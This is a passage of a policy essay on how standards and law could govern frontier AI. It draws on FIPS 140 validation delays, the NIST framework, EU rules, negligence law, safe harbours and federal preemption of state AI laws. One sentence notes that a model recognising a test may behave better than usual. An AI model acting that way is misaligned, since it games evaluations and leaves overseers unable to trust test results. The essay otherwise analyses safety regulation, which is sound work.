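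A certificate covers a particular version of a module in a particular configuration. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, the corrected version is no longer the one that the laboratory tested. NIST acknowledges that this creates a dilemma for agencies, which need to install fixes promptly but also need to stay with validated products. At a 2016 talk, a NIST technical director, Apostol Vassilev, described vendors as asking "do I fix my CVE or maintain my validation?", according to notes by the blogger bubbva (2016). (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.)

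The dilemma is serious because validation can take more than a year. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* puts the wait for government review at around 390 to 400 days shortly before a reform in 2024. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Amazon module joined NIST's list of modules in process in February 2024 and was still there 866 days later. It spent the first 363 days waiting for a review to begin, and the review lasted 88 days. At a rate of one every 86 days, ten new AI models would have come out during those 866 days.

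To illustrate the risk of a wait like that with invented numbers, suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of exploiting a known flaw, and the fix has a 2% chance of introducing an equally serious one. An agency that waits 13 months for a validated version has a 49% chance of having the known flaw exploited, compared with a 2% chance of introducing a new flaw if it installs the fix immediately.

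In January 2025, FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that approves cloud services for agencies, said it generally prefers an unvalidated module without known flaws to a validated one with them. It also expects companies to show that vendors submit major new versions for validation within six months of release. As a result, Bouncy Castle (2025), a cryptographic software project, was offering prompt fixes for its validated modules by August, more than eight years after Vassilev described the problem.

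Replacing the standard itself took about as long. Version 140-2 dates from 2001. The government approved its successor, 140-3, in March 2019 and began accepting modules for validation in September 2020, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. NIST stopped accepting new modules under 140-2 in April 2022. The first four 140-3 certificates, all for Apple products, came out that December, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022). For the eight months in between, vendors could apply only under a version that no module had yet passed. Agencies could keep buying products with 140-2 certificates for new systems until September 2026.

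The move to version 140-3 took seven and a half years, even though NIST says there were few major changes to the technical requirements. Version 140-3 mostly refers to an international standard, specifically its 2012 edition, so the requirements were already seven years old when the government approved them.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers. Jason Lawlor of the testing laboratory Lightship Security estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff, with 236 modules in process in September 2025 (Lawlor, 2025). The programme hoped that reviewing some modules less fully would clear the queue by mid-2026. But in July 2026 it had 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP (2026).

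Since June 2024, NIST has also issued interim certificates that last two years instead of five. NIST says these have greatly sped up its processing, but Lawlor thought they had done little to shorten waiting times. The testing laboratory atsec pointed out in *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that the certificates also provide less assurance, because the reviews are less rigorous.

If an AI certificate covered only one exact version of a model, a developer would lose its certificate by retraining the model to resist a new jailbreak, so it might put off the fix. A frontier AI standard would need to specify which changes a developer can make without a new assessment.

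FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) lets companies use updates to a validated module, but not new algorithms that nobody has validated. A similar rule for AI would let developers fix safeguards freely but require a new assessment for new capabilities. This would be harder to apply, because a new algorithm is visible in the code, while a developer may not know that an update has made its model better at biology until somebody tests it.

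Automatic tests could show that an update had broken a safeguard, but they couldn't replace a full assessment. NIST has automated its tests of encryption algorithms, and vendors can run them on every release. Those tests rely on known correct outputs, which don't exist for a model's replies to dangerous questions. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than usual.

### Naming the outcome and leaving the method open

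NIST's Cybersecurity Framework goes out of date more slowly because it describes outcomes and lets each organisation choose its methods. NIST published it in 2014 and has revised it twice, in 2018 and 2024. The current version has 106 outcomes in six groups, ranging from governance to recovery from an attack. One outcome is "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated." An organisation can achieve this with passwords, fingerprints or hardware keys. NIST could reverse its advice on changing passwords without revising the Framework. NIST also keeps the links from each outcome to more detailed guidance in an online catalogue, which it can update separately.

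This flexibility makes the Framework hard to audit. One hospital might give its staff hardware keys while another accepts six-letter passwords, and both could say they authenticate their users. To fail the second hospital, an auditor would need a rule from another source. The Framework wasn't really designed as a pass-or-fail test, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. An organisation compares its current practice with a target it sets for itself, and it can keep both private. This helps companies that want to improve but puts little pressure on the rest.

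A frontier AI standard in this style might read, "The developer identifies dangerous capabilities before release." That wording could stay unchanged through all 42 releases in the table above, so it would avoid lock-in. But the standard would lose most of its value as a floor, because the three developers that allow 30, 10 and 0 days of outside testing could all claim to meet it. The one that allows no outside testing could point to its own tests.

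Making each developer publish its method and results could recover some of that value. An auditor could then check that the developer had followed the method, and outside experts could judge whether the method was any good. Each developer could adopt a better test as soon as one appeared. Comparing developers would remain difficult, though, because they might all use different tests.

### A stable core with annexes that change

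The separate specifications implied by Roberts and Ziosi's reasoning could instead be technical annexes to the standard. The same committee would then write both a core of lasting duties and the annexes, and would update the annexes much more often.

FIPS 140-3 already has something like this structure. The main requirements are in the international standard, and NIST publishes the details in separate documents, which it can revise without replacing the standard. It has revised the one on how laboratories format their submissions. But the separate documents did not prevent the long queues, because most of the waiting comes after the rules are written, when officials review the products.

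ANSI's rules limit how far INCITS could go with this approach. Any part of a document that hasn't gone through the consensus process can't contain requirements that a company must meet to conform. If a small technical group, on its own, updated an annex to call for 20 days of outside testing, developers could ignore it and still conform.

A committee can make urgent changes faster through a provisional amendment. It holds a ballot of at least two weeks, needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and then allows at least a week for members to respond to comments. It doesn't have to try to resolve the comments or offer an appeal. The committee must start putting the same change through the normal process within 45 days, and the provisional version expires after two years at most. In principle, a committee could replace a failed test in about three weeks, long before the next model came out.

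Using this route for every update would defeat the purpose of a consensus standard, because outsiders would lose many of their chances to object. The route also wouldn't help if more than a third of the voters were developers who disliked the new test.

The total delay would still be much longer than three weeks. Suppose outside researchers take six months to discover that a test no longer works, the committee takes three weeks to replace it, and developers have three months to switch. That adds up to about 295 days, in which three more models would appear, compared with the 30 that could appear during a five-year review followed by two years of rewriting. The committee's work would account for only 7% of the 295 days, so speeding it up would help much less than finding failures sooner.

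The committee would also have to decide whether the quick route could remove requirements as well as add them. Allowing only additions would prevent companies from using it to get rid of inconvenient tests. But the password rule needed removing, and it would have had to wait for a full revision. A reasonable compromise would be to let the committee drop a test quickly if it published evidence that the test had stopped working. The test would then return at the end of the two-year limit unless the full process confirmed the decision.

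A committee might put thresholds described in words in the core and leave any numbers to the annexes along with the tests, since OpenAI's description of its Critical cyber threshold outlasted many of the company's safeguards. The core could also require developers to report failed tests and keep old models for retesting, since both would help people learn sooner that a test no longer works.

This design would suit frontier AI better than a single document on a five-year cycle, if someone has the staff to assess developers against each new annex. There are far fewer frontier developers than cryptographic modules, but each assessment would be much harder. If an assessment took 400 days, as the government's review of cryptographic modules has, the developer would have released four newer models before it received a certificate for the first.

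## How law makes a standard a minimum or a maximum

Legislatures and courts decide the legal consequences of meeting or missing a standard, however often a committee updates it. A law can require developers to follow the standard, protect those who follow it from lawsuits, or stop states from requiring more.

Suppose INCITS has published its standard, which requires developers to give outside experts 10 days to find out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. The experts test the model with its safeguards on. The standard doesn't require a stripped-model test, in which they would repeat the trial on a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The omission matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can usually retrain it to stop refusing. A state legislature wants developers to run the stripped-model test, and after an accident, a court may ask why a developer didn't.

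### Laws that refer to standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because the law requires only a description of this approach, a developer could probably satisfy it by writing that it had read the INCITS standard and adopted half of it. A developer that had adopted none of it might even satisfy the law by explaining why.

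SB 53 makes a developer's own promises binding. A company that writes "we conform to the INCITS standard" must do so or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while one that writes "our work is informed by the INCITS standard" has promised very little. The law therefore gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. The state would also have no grounds to demand a stripped-model test that a developer had never promised.

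New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar enough that a federal draft of June 2026 could borrow heavily from all three, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Of the three, only Illinois's requires third-party audits. Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's federal proposal would test whether a developer had followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention a stripped-model test, an auditor would not flag its absence.

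The wording is mild for political reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

The federal draft became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as still before a House committee. Section 4 is worded slightly more strongly than SB 53. A developer's framework must include information on how the developer "carries out" the work of incorporating "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". A company could hardly answer that it incorporates none, but it could choose which ones. If it disliked the INCITS standard, it might point to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead.

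So neither "describe" nor "incorporate" creates much of a minimum. In the FRONTIER Act, the minimum comes from section 3, which gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations on what every framework must contain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that developers' frameworks would have to conform to these regulations. The Under Secretary could adopt the INCITS standard, probably by dated reference, and add the stripped-model test to it. The standard would then be part of a minimum that could rise, because the Under Secretary would have to review the regulations every year. But unlike ARI's plan, the July bill does not require the minimum to keep rising.

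Some laggards would escape this minimum. Only developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years would have to publish a framework. The Under Secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply might have to publish a report on the model, but not a framework.

### What following the European rules earns a developer

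The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The company has to test the model using methods that reflect the state of the art, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

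A company that signs the Code may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof. Relying on the Code also simplifies dealings with the European Commission, which must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it could compare its own measures with those in the Code.

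Two features make the Code less likely to become a ceiling. Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, and the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond accepted best practice. They must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year. If one developer invents a better test, the others may have to adopt it even if the Code has not been amended.

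The same vagueness makes enforcement harder. The Code requires signatories to try to draw out as much from a model as people who might realistically misuse it could, but it doesn't explicitly require testing the model with its safeguards removed. Officials could argue that a thief would remove the safeguards, so the developer has to test without them. The developer could reply that its security makes theft unrealistic. Both arguments are reasonable, so someone would have to decide case by case.

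A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give developers much stronger protection. Companies that follow one get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume they meet the legal duties the standard covers. No such standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force. The Commission's main request on AI concerns high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants.

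If a harmonised standard for general-purpose models were published without the stripped-model test, the developer would be in a stronger position, because it could argue that the standard covers testing and that it had run every test listed. The Commission could answer that the Act still requires state-of-the-art methods, so an outdated standard no longer covers the whole duty. A government could also formally object to the standard, and the Commission might then withdraw the standard's legal recognition. Until that happened, the presumption would favour the developer. A formal standard could therefore be a lower ceiling than the looser Code it replaced, particularly if nobody revised it.

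### A court that asks for more than the industry does

In March 1928, two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs that heard the forecasts took shelter.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not supplying radios, even though most tug companies did not supply them at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that an industry's custom is often a good guide to reasonable care, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. American courts have applied the same principle to negligence in general.

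In a negligence case, a standard is evidence of what a careful company would do. A developer that ignored the 10 days of outside testing would have a hard time justifying that to a jury, even if no statute required the testing. A developer that did the 10 days could cite them as evidence of care, but the victims could still argue that it should also have run the stripped-model test. A voluntary standard used this way puts pressure on developers that fall short of it without limiting what anyone can ask of the leading ones.

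Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the stripped-model test costs $1 million and would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $500,000 and the developer may skip it. Whether the developer was negligent therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and a jury would estimate it knowing that the disaster had happened.

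Courts have other limits as a source of safety rules. They act after someone has been hurt, and the victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. A judgment might also exceed what the developer could pay. Still, a developer that expects to pay even half of the $5 million has a financial reason to spend $1 million on the test, whether or not the committee requires it.

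### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces a company's reason to do more than a standard requires. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against tort claims that their failure to take reasonable precautions led to a data breach. To use the defence, a business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 family. PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, counts only in combination with another framework.

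Ohio's legislators wrote into the act that they intended it as an incentive, not to create a minimum standard or make businesses liable for ignoring the frameworks. The law may still improve practice among companies with the weakest security, because a small company with no security programme gains something by starting one. But a company that already conforms gains no further protection under the act by doing more.

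Ohio's law deals fairly well with outdated standards. When a standards body revises a listed framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version if they want to keep the defence, so the defence is not permanently tied to the 2018 edition. The law deals less well with flexible standards such as NIST's framework, because a court may still have to decide whether a particular programme reasonably conforms, which is close to the question the defence was supposed to avoid.

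Connecticut chose a narrower incentive in 2021. A business there that follows a recognised framework is protected from punitive damages after a data breach, unless it was grossly negligent, but it still has to compensate the victims. Under this approach, the developer in the stripped-model example would still weigh the $1 million cost of the test against a $5 million expected loss. With a complete defence, it would have no expected legal liability to weigh against that cost.

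An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers certified by approved private bodies a similar defence against claims for injury or property damage. Supporters hope that companies will voluntarily accept outside scrutiny in return for legal certainty, and some that would otherwise avoid it might well do so. But the protection would do most harm where the standard had a gap, because victims of a danger it had missed would have nobody to sue.

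In its June blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" and wants developers to remain accountable for severe harms. Khan notes that the blueprint states this only as a principle. Someone would still have to turn it into a workable liability rule, and she thinks the force of OpenAI's other proposals depends on that.

The FRONTIER Act contains a safe harbour for the independent verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The Act's definition of wilful misconduct excludes conduct consistent with the verifier's obligations and the Under Secretary's regulations and guidelines.

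A sensible argument for this is that few firms would agree to assess models that might cause billions of dollars in damage if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But if the regulations omit the stripped-model test, a verifier can omit it too without risking liability. It could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Those rules give it some reason to keep looking for better tests, although the government would have to notice the problem before revoking the licence.

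### What states could no longer require

OpenAI calls its plan for state laws "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states develop rules first, Congress adopts the parts they agree on, and federal law then displaces state laws on the same risks. The plan would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also strengthen CAISI and add common standards so that one audit could count in several places.

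Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have restricted state laws for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies' power, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

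The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional news. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. But the narrower preemption no longer had a time limit, and ARI objected that this would permanently restrict the states.

Under the July bill, states could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling the public or the government about catastrophic risks, having outsiders assess those risks, and reporting incidents. "New" could mean only obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 unaffected. But Rep. Trahan's office, in its summary of the bill, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets,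 which indicates a broader aim.

This clause would restrict a state that wanted to require the stripped-model test. The bill covers evaluation by anyone other than the developer, and any requirement to give outsiders access to a model for such an evaluation. A state could perhaps require the developer to run the test itself, because in-house testing doesn't seem to fall within any of the three areas. But the state couldn't make the developer publish the result or let anyone check it, so the requirement would be nearly impossible to enforce.

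The bill leaves states one useful power, to set rules for the AI systems that their own governments buy and use. California could refuse to buy any model that hadn't passed a stripped-model test, but this would influence only developers that want to sell to the state.

### The months between two sets of rules

Khan warns that Congress could remove state law before the federal replacement works. Writing about OpenAI's blueprint, she points out that preemption can begin immediately, but the methods for evaluating models and the certified firms to apply them don't yet exist. SB 53 is already in force, with definitions and penalties.

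The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how this could happen. Its preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply from enactment, before the federal duties begin.

| Time after enactment | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| At once | States can no longer impose new obligations in the three areas |
| 180 days | The Under Secretary's regulations on frameworks and verifiers are due |
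| One year | Large developers must have published a framework and hired an auditor |

If courts read the preemption clause as covering existing laws, then for up to a year neither California nor the federal government might be able to punish a developer for having no framework. Most large developers would probably keep their published frameworks during that time, if only to avoid embarrassment, but laggards would have the least reason to, and they are the developers for whom the duty matters most.

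The gap would be longer if officials missed their deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the bill would create an unprepared and underpowered office. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write the minimum requirements, but it doesn't bring state law back if the regulations are late.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how the gap could become permanent. Developers might persuade a court that the duty to publish safety information violates their right to free speech. The bill doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties, so a court could strike down the duties and leave the ban on state rules in place. The post suggests that adding one sentence would fix this. A similar sentence could delay preemption in each area until the federal rules for that area were in force, which would also address much of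 Khan's warning.

### When meeting a federal minimum also blocks a lawsuit

The July bill would not stop states from enforcing laws that don't single out AI developers. Ordinary negligence law should therefore still apply, and victims could argue that a developer should have run the stripped-model test. This would keep the federal minimum from becoming a complete ceiling.

The history of airbags suggests some caution about relying on common-law liability. Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord without an airbag when she hit a tree in 1992. The federal safety standard for 1987 cars required automatic restraints in only some vehicles and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other types. Her family argued that Honda had been negligent to leave out the airbag. Federal law provided that meeting a safety standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability.

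In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the Geiers by five votes to four, in *Geier v. American Honda*. The majority concluded that the government had deliberately sought a mix of restraints, introduced gradually, and that a state court would defeat that purpose if it penalised Honda for choosing something other than an airbag. The federal standard therefore acted as a ceiling that protected Honda, although the statute's wording seemed to rule this out.

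The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* in 2011. A federal standard had allowed manufacturers to fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain seats. A passenger wearing only a lap belt died, and her family sued. The Court let the lawsuit continue because giving manufacturers that choice was not an important aim for the government, which had mainly doubted that lap-and-shoulder belts were worth the cost.

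The reasons officials gave for their regulations could therefore decide a case about the stripped-model test years later. If they had written that developers should be free to choose among testing methods because variety helps research, a developer could cite *Geier*. If they had left the test out because it seemed expensive, or because nobody had thought of it, *Williamson* would help the victims. Regulators who want their standard to remain a floor should explain that developers may need to do more than it requires.

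### The case for one national rule

Representative Scott Peters, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, prefers clear and uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House also wants Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but would leave states some authority.

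The argument is partly about cost, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make one version for Illinois and another for New York. In his draft statute, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that conflicting state rules fragment safety practices and make it harder to compete, especially for start-ups and open-source developers.

Ball's point about fragmented safety practices deserves more attention than the cost. Suppose three states each require a 10-day stripped-model test, with different questions and approved testers. A developer would spend 30 days on the tests and get three results that nobody can compare. The few people qualified to run such tests would do much the same work three times. A single 20-day national test would be quicker and might find more.

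The federal government also has resources that states lack, which OpenAI lists as classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers. A state agency asked to judge a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might not be allowed to see the information it needed. There is also a democratic argument for federal rules, because a strict rule in California affects people in Ohio, who have no vote there.

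So far, however, the state laws differ little. OpenAI itself describes the three laws as showing a consensus, and CSIS finds the same four measures recurring in American and international rules. If the laws are that similar, complying with all three shouldn't cost much more than complying with one. A federal law could also copy them without losing much protection now, and states would mainly lose the chance to require something better later.

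A rough calculation shows what that chance might be worth. Suppose each of three states has a 20% chance every year of adopting a test that developers ought to run, and the federal regulator has the same chance. If only the federal regulator can act, the average wait is five years. If any of the four can act, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

and the average wait falls to about 20 months. Since developers train one model for the whole country, a single state's requirement could protect everyone.

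The same arithmetic applies to useless tests. If each of the four states has a 20% chance a year of adopting one, developers will probably face a useless test within two years. The value of the states' freedom to add tests therefore depends on whether legislatures are more likely to adopt a missing test than an unnecessary one, and on how easily they repeal their mistakes. That freedom is more valuable the more slowly federal officials update their own rules.

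American law on car pollution offers a compromise between a minimum and a maximum. For decades, the Clean Air Act let California ask for permission to set stricter emission standards than the federal ones. Other states could adopt either set of standards but couldn't write their own. Manufacturers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, and California could try out stricter limits before the rest of the country. The arrangement depended on federal politicians tolerating it, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel several of California's permissions.

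### Letting states go further

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update would apparently keep stricter state rules on the subjects where the July bill would have blocked them. Even if the federal regulations were worded identically under both versions, they would change from the most a state could require in those areas to the least a developer had to do anywhere.

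California could then require outside experts to run the stripped-model test in addition to the 10 days of testing in the federal rules. Any developer offering its model there would have to allow the test. The revision would also reduce the danger of a gap if it let states keep enforcing their existing laws while officials wrote the federal rules.

Much would depend on how the final text defined "stricter". Adding a test to the federal list is clearly stricter. But California might want to replace the 10-day trial with a stripped-model test that took five days and caught more of the dangerous models. A developer could argue that the state had weakened the rule because the new test was shorter. If courts agreed, California could still add its better test, but developers would have to keep running the old one too until federal officials removed it.
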